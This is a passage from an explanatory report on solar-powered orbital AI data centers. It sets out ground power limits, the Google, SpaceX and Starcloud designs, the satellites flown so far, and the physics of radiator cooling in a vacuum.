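# Orbital data centers powered by space solar: can they get around power limits on the ground?

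## Why orbit looks like a way around power limits on the ground

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, whose main job is general computing and which makes its own electricity from solar panels. Google, SpaceX and the startup Starcloud have proposed versions that carry the kind of chips that run artificial intelligence on the ground and exchange data with Earth by radio or laser. The hardware flown so far is small. The idea draws interest mainly because companies that want to run more AI chips have increasing trouble getting power to them on the ground, while sunlight above the atmosphere is strong and, in the right orbit, almost constant.

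### What an AI data center draws

Data centers keep their servers in racks, cabinets roughly the size of a large refrigerator. A rack of ordinary servers draws something like ten kilowatts, while a rack full of current AI chips can draw more than a hundred. At that rate, a gigawatt (a million kilowatts) runs fewer than ten thousand AI racks, since some of the power goes to cooling.

A 100-megawatt data center can use as much power as 100,000 households, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The International Energy Agency (2025) compared the power use of a typical large cloud facility to that of 100,000 households, the largest one under construction to 2 million, and the largest announced to 5 million. At that rate, the last two would use roughly 2 and 5 gigawatts, and 5 gigawatts is about what five large nuclear reactors produce.

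Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's spring forecast had them using 950 by 2030, about 3% of world demand, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The agency's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the 2030 figure to 1,000. AI-optimized facilities account for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The new forecast implies growth of about 16% a year, close to the 17% recorded in 2025.

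The same outlook also gives capacity, the most power that facilities could draw at once, which is more useful for comparison with satellites. The world has about 120 gigawatts of data centers now and should add another 120 before 2030, three quarters of it for AI, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, suggests that orbit would start to matter at a tenth of new capacity. A tenth of the 120 gigawatts the IEA expects to be added is 12 gigawatts.

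These forecasts describe what the IEA thinks the industry can build, which may be much less than the industry wants to buy. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) notes that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Yet the agency's 2030 forecast barely changed, from 945 terawatt-hours in April 2025 to 950 a year later, which it attributes to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. Its latest outlook lists advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the items in shortest supply. Satellites need the packaging and memory chips as much as data centers on the ground do, so orbit can relieve only the shortage of power.

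### The queue, and what a takeoff would do to it

Before a large new customer or power plant connects to the grid, the grid operator must study whether existing lines and substations can carry the load, and who will pay for upgrades if they cannot. Projects wait in an interconnection queue, which Forethought says can take up to five years in many US regions. The IEA says that planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the peak demand those grids can support today. It adds that developers will not build all of them, so the length of the queue overstates the shortage.

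The queue also seems to slow companies without stopping them. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 purpose-built AI sites, whose combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years. It should reach about 50 when the sites are complete. Some developers skip the queue by running their own gas turbines on site, though turbine makers have backlogs too.

The queue would hurt far more in an AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up AI development so much that capability and demand for computing grow much faster than before. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company with more chips in effect has more researchers. Those researchers improve the next systems, which make every chip worth more, and the cycle repeats.

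At the IEA's pace, demand doubles about every five years, so a developer who joins a five-year connection queue today will get power when demand is twice as high. If demand instead doubled every year, it would be 32 times as high by then, and getting power two years sooner would be worth a large premium. The yearly doubling is only an illustration, but it explains why people who expect a takeoff care more about how quickly they can get power than about what it costs.

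Neither published forecast covers an AI takeoff. One projects steady growth of 16% a year, and Forethought's estimates explicitly assume no transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. A takeoff also wouldn't automatically favor orbit, because satellites need factories, rockets and launch pads, which would be no more ready than the grid for a sudden jump in demand.

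### Sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit

Low Earth orbit (LEO) means altitudes up to about 2,000 km, and most of the proposals use 500 to 1,000 km. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half. In most such orbits, it spends up to about a third of each lap in Earth's shadow, so it needs batteries that charge and discharge about fifteen times a day.

The dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids nearly all of this. It runs close to both poles and follows the line between the day side and the night side, so the Sun is always to one side of the satellite's path. The pull of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit, and with the right combination of altitude and tilt, the plane turns exactly once a year and keeps pace with the Sun. Without the bulge, the plane would keep pointing the same way relative to the stars, and after three months the satellite would be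 flying over noon and midnight. There is usually still a short season of brief eclipses, and Forethought estimates that such an orbit gets 95% of the sunlight it would get in a year without eclipses. However, operators cannot choose what the satellites fly over, which lengthens the signal delay to some places on the ground.

Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts, or about 11,900 kilowatt-hours over a year of constant sunlight. At a 95% capacity factor, the total is about 11,300. A silicon panel that converts 22% of the light, with cells covering 90% of its surface, delivers about 270 watts per square meter, so a gigawatt takes about 3.7 square kilometers of panel. *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), a white paper from Starcloud, then called Lumen Orbit, shows a 5-gigawatt array as a square 4 km on a side. On the paper's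 own assumptions, the side should be nearer 4.3 km.

On the ground, clear sunlight at midday delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, the figure that manufacturers use to rate their panels. Night, low sun and cloud take away most of the rest. Engineers sum up these losses in the capacity factor: the energy a plant delivers in a year, divided by what it would deliver at full rated power around the clock. If the panels are the same in both places, their efficiency more or less cancels out, and the advantage of orbit is

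(1,361 ÷ 1,000) × (0.95 ÷ capacity factor on the ground).

Published estimates of this ratio differ mostly because they use different ground panels for comparison. Google's design study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), gives "up to 8×", Starcloud's paper gives over 5, and Forethought gives 3 to 5.

| Source | Published ratio | Panel on the ground | Its capacity factor | Ratio from the formula |
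|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | up to 8 | mid-latitude | about 16% (worked back from the 8) | 8 |
| Feilden and colleagues | over 5 | median US solar farm | 24% | 5.4 |
| Forethought | 3 to 5 | good site | 28% to 32% | 4.0 to 4.6 |

Google's team cites a solar radiation database for its 16% figure without showing the calculation, but the figure is believable for a fairly cloudy temperate region. Feilden and colleagues say that solar projects in northern Europe typically stay under 10%, for which the formula gives 13 or more. Counting only the hours of sun and ignoring its greater strength in orbit gives 3, the lower end of Forethought's range.

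The comparison with a good site seems the fairest. Much AI work does not need to be near its users, so anyone building a solar-powered data center on the ground would look for a desert. Orbit's advantage is therefore a factor of around 4 to 4.6 when the panel is new.

The ratio shrinks over time because radiation degrades solar cells. Forethought assumes that ordinary silicon cells lose 8% of their output a year in orbit, which leaves 66% after five years. Averaged over those five years, the ratio drops to between 3.3 and 3.8, and the operator has to launch an array about one and a half times as large as it needs at first. Feilden and colleagues are much more optimistic, citing losses of 0.15% a year and counting on very thin silicon cells that recover from radiation damage when warm. Forethought reports losses that low for space-grade cells, but those cost $50 to $100 per watt, compared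 with $0.20 to $0.50 for commercial silicon.

A ratio of 4 is also less valuable than it sounds, because panels on the ground are cheap. Feilden and colleagues themselves put the cells at $0.03 per watt, and at that price a developer in Arizona can buy four times as many. Supplying power at night costs more. In Forethought's model of an off-grid data center powered only by solar, batteries make up 69% of the cost of the power system. An operator who accepts gas turbines as backup avoids most of that cost, so the strength of the case for orbit depends a good deal on whether turbines are available.

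Solar-powered data centers on the ground also need a lot of land. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of them would take up 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers. Each site needs its own local approvals, whereas a satellite operator deals with a few national agencies and can then keep launching under the same licence.

### Sending the computing to the power

Space-based solar power means collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the energy down for use on Earth. Isaac Asimov put a solar station in orbit in his 1941 story "Reason", and the engineer Peter Glaser set out a technical design in the journal *Science* in 1968. High launch costs and the difficulty of beaming the energy have held the idea back. A satellite has to turn its electricity into microwaves or laser light and aim them at a large receiver, losing some energy at every conversion.

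An orbital data center uses solar power right next to the panels, so it sends only data to the ground instead of beaming power down. This suits computing unusually well because data weighs nothing, whereas a steel mill in orbit would still have to bring the steel down. The drawback is that everything else in the data center has to be launched with the panels, including the chips, the cooling system and whatever is needed to replace failed parts.

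### The case, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument that orbit can get AI around power limits on the ground needs eight things to be true.

1. **Ground power is the limit.** Companies could obtain and use more chips than they can find electricity for, and the gap will last.
2. **Orbital sunlight is plentiful.** A panel in a dawn-dusk orbit collects several times what it would on the ground, and the orbit has room for enough panels. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that terawatts (thousands of gigawatts) of computing could fit there.
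3. **Heat can be shed.** Almost every watt that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and with no air or water around it a satellite can lose that heat only as infrared light.
4. **Chips survive.** They have to work through years of radiation, and enough of them have to keep working when nobody can repair the others.
5. **Useful work fits the links.** Some AI jobs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, others need almost no exchange, and the connections between satellites are slower than cables inside a building.
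6. **Launch becomes cheap.** Rockets have to carry a kilogram to orbit for a small fraction of today's price.
7. **The total cost competes.** Panels, radiators, launch and lost chips together have to come out near the cost of a data center on the ground, with its power bill.
8. **It can all be built in time.** Factories and launch sites have to reach gigawatts a year while the shortage on the ground still matters.

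Forethought points out that the case for orbital data centers can rest on either hard limits to building on the ground or space becoming clearly cheaper. If no more capacity can be built on the ground, a buyer with idle chips will pay extra for orbit. Otherwise orbit has to be cheaper, which depends almost entirely on launch costs.

Orbit helps only if launch becomes cheap while power on the ground is still the limit. If ground power is the limit in 2027 but launch doesn't become cheap until 2035, the shortage on the ground could be over before orbit can help. An AI takeoff would make this timing harder to meet, because early power would be more valuable and there would be less time to build the rockets.

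## The proposals and the hardware flown so far

The proposals differ mainly in how closely they connect the chips. A company could build one huge structure, fly a group of satellites so close together that they work as one computer, or spread satellites around the planet and give each its own work. The choice determines how much must be built in space and how large a job the chips can share.

### One assembled station

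An assembled station is a single structure that robots or astronauts put together in orbit because it is too big for any rocket to carry whole. All its chips share the same panels, radiators and cables. The best-known example is Starcloud's 2024 concept, which has a solar array about 4 km on a side that supplies 5 gigawatts. Feilden and colleagues chose that scale because they expected companies to need several gigawatts in one place from 2027 to train the largest AI models.

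In their design, the chips go up in containers with racks, network equipment and cooling already installed. Each container docks with a central spine through a single port that carries electricity, coolant and potentially thousands of pairs of optical fibers. Cooling loops take the heat from the containers to radiators next to the solar array. The paper assumes, very optimistically, that one launch can carry 40 megawatts of computing along with its panels and radiators. Even then, the full station would take 125 launches.

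The main benefit of a station is that ordinary cables can connect the chips. Training an AI model takes many chips that exchange data constantly, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Feilden and colleagues want every container within a few hundred meters of the others, which a shared spine makes possible. They also want the station to last at least ten years, much longer than AI chips stay competitive. An operator could replace a docked container of old chips without replacing the panels.

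Starcloud's array would be hard to build. The International Space Station, the largest structure anyone has assembled in orbit, is 109 m across and took over a decade to put together. Starcloud's array would be about 37 times as wide. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject single stations for Google's project because people or robots would have to assemble them, the extra structure would add mass, and avoiding collisions would be harder. On collisions, Feilden and colleagues argue from the space station's experience that small debris does little harm when it hits a solar array. They say the station must be able to move quickly out of the way of larger objects, which would be difficult with an array 4 km across.

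Starcloud itself seems to be starting with something much simpler. It expects to run inference (using a finished AI model to answer requests) on individual satellites, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch.

### A tight cluster

A tight cluster is a group of separate satellites, each with its own panels and radiators, that fly close enough together for laser links to replace a data center's cables. Google's Project Suncatcher is the main example. Its illustrative design has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, at an average altitude of 650 km, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 m apart. They would fly that close because fast links need a strong signal, and a laser beam spreads out with distance.

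Each satellite fits inside a rocket and unfolds itself, so nobody has to assemble anything in orbit. A factory can make identical copies, and if one satellite fails, the cluster loses about 1% of its computing power. But the operator has to keep dozens of satellites in formation for years without collisions. In denser formations, the satellites could also block some of the heat from one another's radiators.

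A cluster is also much smaller than Starcloud's station. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the size of each satellite open, but Google eventually wants dozens of its AI chips on each one, according to NEPM's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). If each satellite had the 120 kilowatts that SpaceX plans for its first model, a cluster's 81 satellites would supply about 10 megawatts, and matching Starcloud's 5 gigawatts would take roughly 500 clusters. Doubling a cluster's radius at the same spacing would make room for about four times as many satellites, but Google's published example is closer in scale to a small data center than to the giant sites that AI companies are building on the ground.

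### A scattered fleet

In a scattered fleet, each satellite is a complete small data center that works on its own jobs. Lasers carry requests in and results out, but the satellites don't share work that needs constant communication. The design needs no assembly or formation flying, so it is the easiest to start with. A company can launch one satellite, sell its computing time, and launch another.

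Each job has to fit on the chips inside one satellite or tolerate slow links. Many inference jobs fit, but training the largest models does not. Every satellite also needs its own thrusters, communications and control system, and the operator has to discard the solar panels when the chips wear out or become outdated. SpaceX plans to either burn up its old satellites in the atmosphere or move them to disposal orbits.

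SpaceX's Starmind is the largest proposal of this kind. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has asked for permission to launch up to 51,600 satellites for Project Sunrise. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite radio transmissions, hasn't yet approved that application, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). The startup Cowboy Space proposes turning the rocket's upper stage, which other companies usually discard, into the data center.

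SpaceX applied for up to a million satellites in January 2026, and the FCC approved them in November. At 120 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply 120 gigawatts, as much capacity as the IEA expects the world to add before 2030. Reaching Forethought's threshold of a tenth of new capacity would take 100,000 satellites.

Not all of these satellites would have constant sunlight. In its technical filing to the FCC, SpaceX asked for orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator as well as sun-synchronous ones. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits would need large batteries or have to stop work on Earth's night side. SpaceX cited fast-changing global demand for AI computing as one reason for its choice of orbits.

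SpaceX may also be moving toward clusters, although its FCC filing describes a scattered fleet. In the filing, SpaceX said its satellites would not conduct "proximity operations", meaning that it would not deliberately fly them near other spacecraft. In October, however, Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president in charge of its Starlink internet satellite network, told a conference that Starmind satellites would fly in tight formations to cut the delay between them, according to Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите*. The Vanguard USA reported later that month that the satellites would orbit too far apart to share processing effectively. The filing is the best guide until SpaceX publishes the planned spacing.

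### What a Starmind satellite would look like

SpaceX has revised the design several times since it showed the first model, AI1, in June 2026, so press reports often combine numbers from different versions. For example, Monitorul de Galati's *SpaceX vrea să lanseze până la un milion de sateliţi* describes a satellite 70 to 75 meters long, with a peak power of 250 kilowatts and about 110 square meters of two-sided radiator.

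SpaceX's *Starmind* web page confirmed the length in August, listing a wingspan of 70 m and a height of 20 m for the unfolded satellite. It also listed computing power of 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, well short of 250. In its FCC filing, which mainly covers orbits, radio and debris, SpaceX says it will build different versions of the hardware for different orbits, so the filing doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

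The 110-square-meter figure dates from June. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gives "up to" that area for the 150-kilowatt version, along with spare pumping loops and shielding against tiny meteoroids. Quartz reported that this version has a 150-kilowatt solar array, which would need about 600 square meters of panel at SpaceX's 250 watts per square meter. The chips use 120 kilowatts on average, which leaves some power for pumps, lasers and thrusters, and some allowance for the panels wearing out.

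In July, a month later, SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk raised the peak to 250 kilowatts so that each satellite could carry a full rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with batteries adding power at peak moments, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. In August, Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* reported a larger array and 1,700 square feet (about 158 square meters) of radiator.

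| Reported in 2026 | Source | Average power | Peak power | Solar array | Radiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | TechSpot, Quartz | 120 kW | 150 kW | 150 kW | up to 110 m² |
| July | Basenor | about 160 kW | about 250 kW | – | – |
| August | Engadget | up to 175 kW | – | 210 kW | about 158 m² |
| October | Naked Science | 250 kW | 275 kW | about 250 kW | about 230 m² |

The radiator grew roughly in step with average power between June and August, so in both versions each square meter has to shed about 1.1 kilowatts on average. With the June radiator, the August version's 250-kilowatt peak would require each square meter to shed about 2.3 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 at the June version's peak. The August radiator is therefore a better match for the 250-kilowatt peak than the 110 square meters given in many press reports.

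The October figures are less certain. Nicolls said each satellite would have 250 kilowatts, but Naked Science seems to have estimated the array and radiator figures by scaling up earlier numbers. If the array produced only 250 kilowatts, the chips couldn't draw that much on average, because the rest of the satellite needs power too. Nicolls may have meant the power of the whole satellite, or SpaceX may be planning a larger array.

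Musk compared the June version with one of Nvidia's racks on the ground, which draws 140 kilowatts. So a Starmind satellite is roughly one server rack with its own power station and cooling system. According to Naked Science, Musk also says each satellite will have 20% more power than the International Space Station, while US regulators have approved a mass of at most four tonnes, about a hundredth of the station's. The station shows that generating this much power in orbit and shedding the heat is possible, but SpaceX has to do it with a far lighter machine.

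The chips are the most settled part of the design. NVIDIA (2026) confirmed in August that the first Starmind satellite would use a modified version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that links 72 AI chips so tightly that software can treat them almost as one. In December it presented the orbital version, called Kyber Galaxy. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that this version has 72 Rubin AI chips and 36 Vera processors, takes up a third of the space of the ground version, and can recover from faults caused by radiation. Those are NVIDIA's own claims about hardware that hasn't yet flown. SpaceX says the satellite will accept chips from any supplier, and it plans to switch later to chips from Terafab, a factory project it shares with Tesla.

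SpaceX has given several launch dates. Its website says it will start producing and deploying thousands of satellites "as soon as late 2027". Musk told investors in August that launches would begin in 2027, and Notebookcheck reported that prototypes were due early that year, with volume production later. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reported that the company's stock market listing documents said only that it expected to start deploying them "as early as 2028". The dates are consistent if a prototype flies in 2027 and the fleet follows in 2028. The listing documents deserve more weight than the website because investors can sue over misleading statements in them.

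The licence puts very little pressure on SpaceX, which has to launch one satellite by November 2033 and a tenth of the fleet by November 2035 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most, citing limits on launches, cooling and chip life. He notes that Starship, the rocket SpaceX needs to launch satellites this large in quantity, has reached orbit only twice. Canales discloses that he used to work for Viasat, a satellite operator that petitioned the FCC over the plan, but Starship's flight record is a matter of fact.

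### What has flown

Starcloud launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, in November 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in AI data centers. The chip ran Gemma, a small AI model from Google that anyone can download. Starcloud said it had also used the chip to train a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. A laptop can train a model that small, so the test shows that the chip can do training computations in orbit, but not that thousands of chips could train a large model there.

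An H100 draws at most 700 watts, about 1/200 of the power a current AI rack uses. Starcloud has been planning a larger successor, Starcloud-2, with several chips.

Six months earlier, in May 2025, the Chinese satellite company ADA Space and research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites carrying AI computers, the start of what they call the Three-Body Computing Constellation. They say each satellite can do up to 744 trillion operations per second, well under half of what one H100 can do in similar low-precision arithmetic. The satellites carry an AI model with 8 billion parameters and exchange data by laser at up to 100 gigabits per second.

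The Three-Body satellites mostly process data collected in space, so people can use it without waiting for all of it to be sent down. This has little to do with power shortages on the ground, because the data starts in orbit and the amounts of computing are small. Their laser links are more relevant, but they run at 100 gigabits per second, the top of the 1 to 100 range that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give for commercial equipment, while Google's cluster design needs about 10,000.

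Google launched its test satellite on October 1, 2026, on a SpaceX rocket that carried about 130 payloads. The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centers. Google built it with Planet, a company that operates imaging satellites. Beforehand, the team tested its chips in a proton beam and, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, shook the satellite along all three axes to simulate the launch.

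After about three weeks of checks, the team sent the satellite its first prompt, a request for a haiku about being in space. Gemma 4, one of Google's open AI models, wrote the poem on board, and the satellite sent it down near Svalbard, in the far north of Norway, according to The Vanguard USA. Google called it the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit. The team then asked for limericks and reports on the state of the satellite's systems.

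The satellite's solar panels produce up to 1 kilowatt. It can run only one of its four chips at a time, for just 15 to 20 minutes at a stretch. NEPM attributes this to heat, and The Vanguard USA to the chip's demand for power. Either way, the satellite cannot yet keep its chips busy around the clock, as a data center must. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. He also said that the radiators were among the heaviest parts of the satellite, even though it sheds so little heat.

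Cowboy Space also had a test satellite, Reason-1, on the same rocket. Reason-1 can test the company's computing hardware but not its distinctive plan to turn upper stages into data centers, which depends on a rocket the company is still building.

Starcloud-1 and Google's satellite together have around 2 kilowatts of power, about a sixtieth of what one 120-kilowatt rack on the ground uses. If Reason-1 and each of the 12 Three-Body satellites also had a kilowatt, the total would be 15 kilowatts, an eighth of what one rack uses. A 1-gigawatt data center has thousands of such racks, so everything flown so far provides a negligible share of the supply of computing power.

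The flights did show that at least two types of modern AI processor, neither designed for space, can survive launch and then produce sensible answers, which engineers could not be sure of in advance. The jobs were short, though, and errors that automatic checks don't catch would be easy to miss in output such as a haiku. Google plans to test its chips under heat and radiation over the coming months and hopes to keep the satellite working for a year, so the most useful results on how the chips age should arrive in late 2027.

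The flights provide much less evidence about the rest of the system. A satellite that runs one chip for 20 minutes can store some of the heat in its structure and release it afterwards. One with 72 chips running constantly has to get rid of heat as fast as the chips make it, through large radiators that unfold in orbit and circulate liquid for years without leaking. No company has shown that it can fly dozens of satellites a hundred meters apart or build an orbital data center at a price customers would pay.

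Google next plans to launch a pair of satellites with Planet in 2027 that have more power and a laser link between them, to test the cluster design at small scale. It is aiming for systems that make economic sense in the 2030s, so it can go slowly. SpaceX plans to go straight to full-size satellites. If it launches a working AI1 in 2027, that satellite would have more than a hundred times the power of Google's, and engineers would find out within days whether its radiators can shed enough heat.

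## Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

Cooling is hard in orbit even though space is cold. The sky away from the Sun has an effective temperature of about −270 °C, but cold surroundings cool something quickly only if air or water can carry the heat away, and a vacuum has neither. A thermos flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason, because there is a vacuum between its walls. The astrophysicist Adam Becker makes this comparison in the Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?*, where he says that "basic physical limits" stand in SpaceX's way.

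Comparing the vacuum of space to a thermos leaves out infrared light, which every warm object gives off. A thermos has shiny walls that give off very little of it, whereas engineers coat a radiator to give off as much as possible. Cooling in orbit is therefore limited by how many watts each square meter of radiator can give off, which depends mostly on the radiator's temperature.

### The heat balance

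The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the infrared power that leaves each square meter of a surface:

power = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is 1 for a perfect emitter and about 0.92 for white radiator paint. Heat output rises with the fourth power of T, so a radiator that is 10% hotter in kelvins sheds 46% more heat.

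A flat panel radiates heat from both faces. Feilden and colleagues say in Starcloud's white paper that a black plate one meter square at 20 °C sheds about 838 watts. That figure assumes that the plate is a perfect emitter, giving off 419 watts from each face, and that it absorbs no heat from its surroundings. With an emissivity of 0.92, the plate would shed 770 watts.

The radiator also absorbs some heat. If one face is in full sunlight, its white paint absorbs 9% of that light, or 123 watts per square meter. Sunlight reflected from the Earth and the Earth's own infrared light add another 14 watts, by the white paper's estimate. That leaves a net 633 watts per square meter, about three quarters of the original figure.

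The allowance for the Earth is too low, though. The paint reflects most sunlight, but the Earth's own glow is infrared, at roughly the same wavelengths as the radiator's. A surface that emits well at some wavelength absorbs equally well there, so the paint takes in about 92% of the Earth's infrared, not 9%. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sets up the balance in this way. With that change, and the white paper's other numbers, the Earth adds 63 watts per face. A panel that faces the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit is also edge-on to the Earth, so both faces see it, and the total is about 126 watts. The balance is then

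net heat shed per square meter = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴ − 123 (Sun) − 126 (Earth).

At 20 °C, this leaves 522 watts. The table applies the same balance to a satellite that has to shed 1 megawatt. The hottest case, 97 °C, is Musk's stated target operating temperature, according to Naked Science.

| Radiator temperature | Emitted from both faces | Left after absorbed heat | Panel area for 1 MW | Area with the white paper's allowance |
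|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 770 W/m² | 522 W/m² | 1,920 m² | 1,580 m² |
| 60 °C | 1,285 W/m² | 1,037 W/m² | 965 m² | 870 m² |
| 97 °C | 1,958 W/m² | 1,710 W/m² | 585 m² | 550 m² |

Generating a megawatt takes about 3,700 square meters of solar panel, so the radiator would be about half the size of the solar array at 20 °C and a sixth at 97 °C. Turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun would keep it from absorbing 123 watts of sunlight per square meter, which helps a cool radiator much more than a hot one.

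Turyshev calculates a larger area for 1 megawatt, 2,500 square meters. That figure counts emitting surface, so a panel that emits from both faces would need to be only about half that size. It also allows for other parts of the satellite blocking some of the radiator's view of the sky. These areas are large by the standards of today's satellites, but physics doesn't rule them out.

### From the chip to the radiator

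Heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, so the radiator has to be cooler than the chips, even though the hottest radiator looks best in the table.

The heat passes through the chip's packaging into a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid. The liquid carries it to the radiator, where it spreads from the tubes into the panel and leaves as infrared light. Every step needs a drop in temperature to keep the heat moving, so the chip's temperature is the radiator's plus the sum of the drops.

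Modern chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C, according to Forethought, and the liquid coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip. Forethought concludes that the coolant can reach perhaps 40 to 60 °C. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) also arrive at a ceiling of about 60 °C in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*. They estimate that Nvidia's Rubin chip runs at 85 to 90 °C with 45 °C coolant and reaches about its limit of 105 °C with 60 °C coolant.

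The 60 °C row of the table is therefore about the best that current chips allow. Running a radiator at 97 °C would require chips that can work at roughly 110 to 140 °C. If Musk's 97 °C is the chip temperature, the radiators would have to be a good deal cooler.

Hotter chips also waste more electricity, because more current leaks through their transistors. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that raising the coolant from 35 to 60 °C increases the energy a chip uses per token (a word or piece of a word) by about a third. On the heat balance above, each square meter of radiator sheds 50% more heat at 60 °C than at 35 °C. But the satellite has a third more heat to shed for the same work, so its radiator is only about 10% smaller, while its solar array has to be a third larger. The energy estimate extrapolates from a single published operating point, so it could be well off, but it suggests that running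 hotter saves much less radiator area than the fourth-power law implies.

Pumping the liquid also takes power. Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms, so carrying 120 kilowatts with a 10-degree rise takes just under 3 kilograms of water a second. Halving the rise would keep the whole panel closer to its maximum temperature but double the flow. Turyshev points out that faster flow also needs more pressure, so the pump's power grows faster than the flow.

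Letting the coolant boil at the chips and condense in the radiator can reduce the flow, since boiling absorbs far more heat per kilogram than warming does. A heat pipe uses the same cycle in a sealed tube, where a wick draws the liquid back to the hot end without a pump. But a flat heat pipe works only over about a meter, so a satellite with all its chips in one rack needs a pumped loop. Water carries heat well but can freeze and burst a pipe if the satellite loses power, and TechSpot considers ammonia more likely for Starmind.

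### What a heat pump would gain

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from something cool to something hotter, as a refrigerator does. In principle, it could keep the coolant at 60 °C while the radiator runs at 97 °C. Feilden and colleagues say this would greatly increase the heat shed per square meter of radiator, though they think a design without heat pumps can work.

Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy a heat pump needs to move a given amount of heat. As a fraction of that heat, it equals the temperature difference divided by the cooler temperature in kelvins. From 60 to 97 °C, that is 37 ÷ 333, or about 11%. If a real machine needs twice the minimum, a satellite with 1 megawatt of heat would use another 220 kilowatts to run its heat pump. That electricity also becomes heat, so the radiator has to shed 1.22 megawatts.

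A heat pump would shrink the radiator from 965 square meters to about 715, but it would need about 820 square meters of extra solar panel and add a compressor that nobody could repair. Forethought judges that heat pumps are not worth the trouble, and this estimate supports that view unless radiators turn out to be several times heavier per square meter than solar panels.

### What radiators weigh

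Engineers agree on the heat balance, more or less. They disagree much more about how many kilograms it takes to shed a kilowatt.

The International Space Station has the largest radiators now in orbit. It sheds 70 kilowatts through six arrays of eight panels each, according to Hindustan Times' *The out-of-this-world plan to run AI from orbit*. Forethought puts their performance at about 13 watts per kilogram, or 77 kilograms per kilowatt. At that rate, a 120-kilowatt Starmind satellite would need more than 9 tonnes of radiators, but its licence reportedly allows at most 4 tonnes for the whole satellite.

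The station's radiators are a poor guide to what is possible. Engineers designed them in the 1990s around the needs of a crew, and the ammonia leaves them at about −40 °C. Forethought estimates that radiators running at 20 to 40 °C would shed 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter. Radiators have also been a small part of the cost of most satellites, so companies have had little reason to make them lighter.

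Forethought's own estimate starts with a carbon-fiber panel 1.5 mm thick, which weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter. Pipes, pumps and fluid add 50%, for a total of 3.6 kilograms. At 20 °C, the panel sheds 633 watts per square meter, or about 175 watts per kilogram. A thinner panel at 40 °C would shed about 360 watts per kilogram. Forethought uses the white paper's low allowance for heat from the Earth. The fuller allowance reduces these figures to about 145 and 315 watts per kilogram, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the weight.

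Forethought reports that carbon-composite radiators shed about seven times as much heat per kilogram as conventional metal fins in NASA ground tests. From this, it infers that a whole cooling system would shed about 90 watts per kilogram, seven times the space station's figure. This assumes that pumps and pipes would become lighter along with the fins, which seems optimistic.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a still lighter design, with thousands of small computers strung along a cable. Each computer would have a 5-kilogram radiator, 2 m by 3 m, that sheds 2 kilowatts and keeps the electronics at about 80 °C.

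| Radiator | Evidence | Watts per kg | Mass to shed 120 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | flown | 13 | 9.2 t |
| NASA carbon composite, scaled up by Forethought | ground tests of radiator hardware | about 90 | 1.3 t |
| Forethought, 20 °C | calculation | about 175 | 0.7 t |
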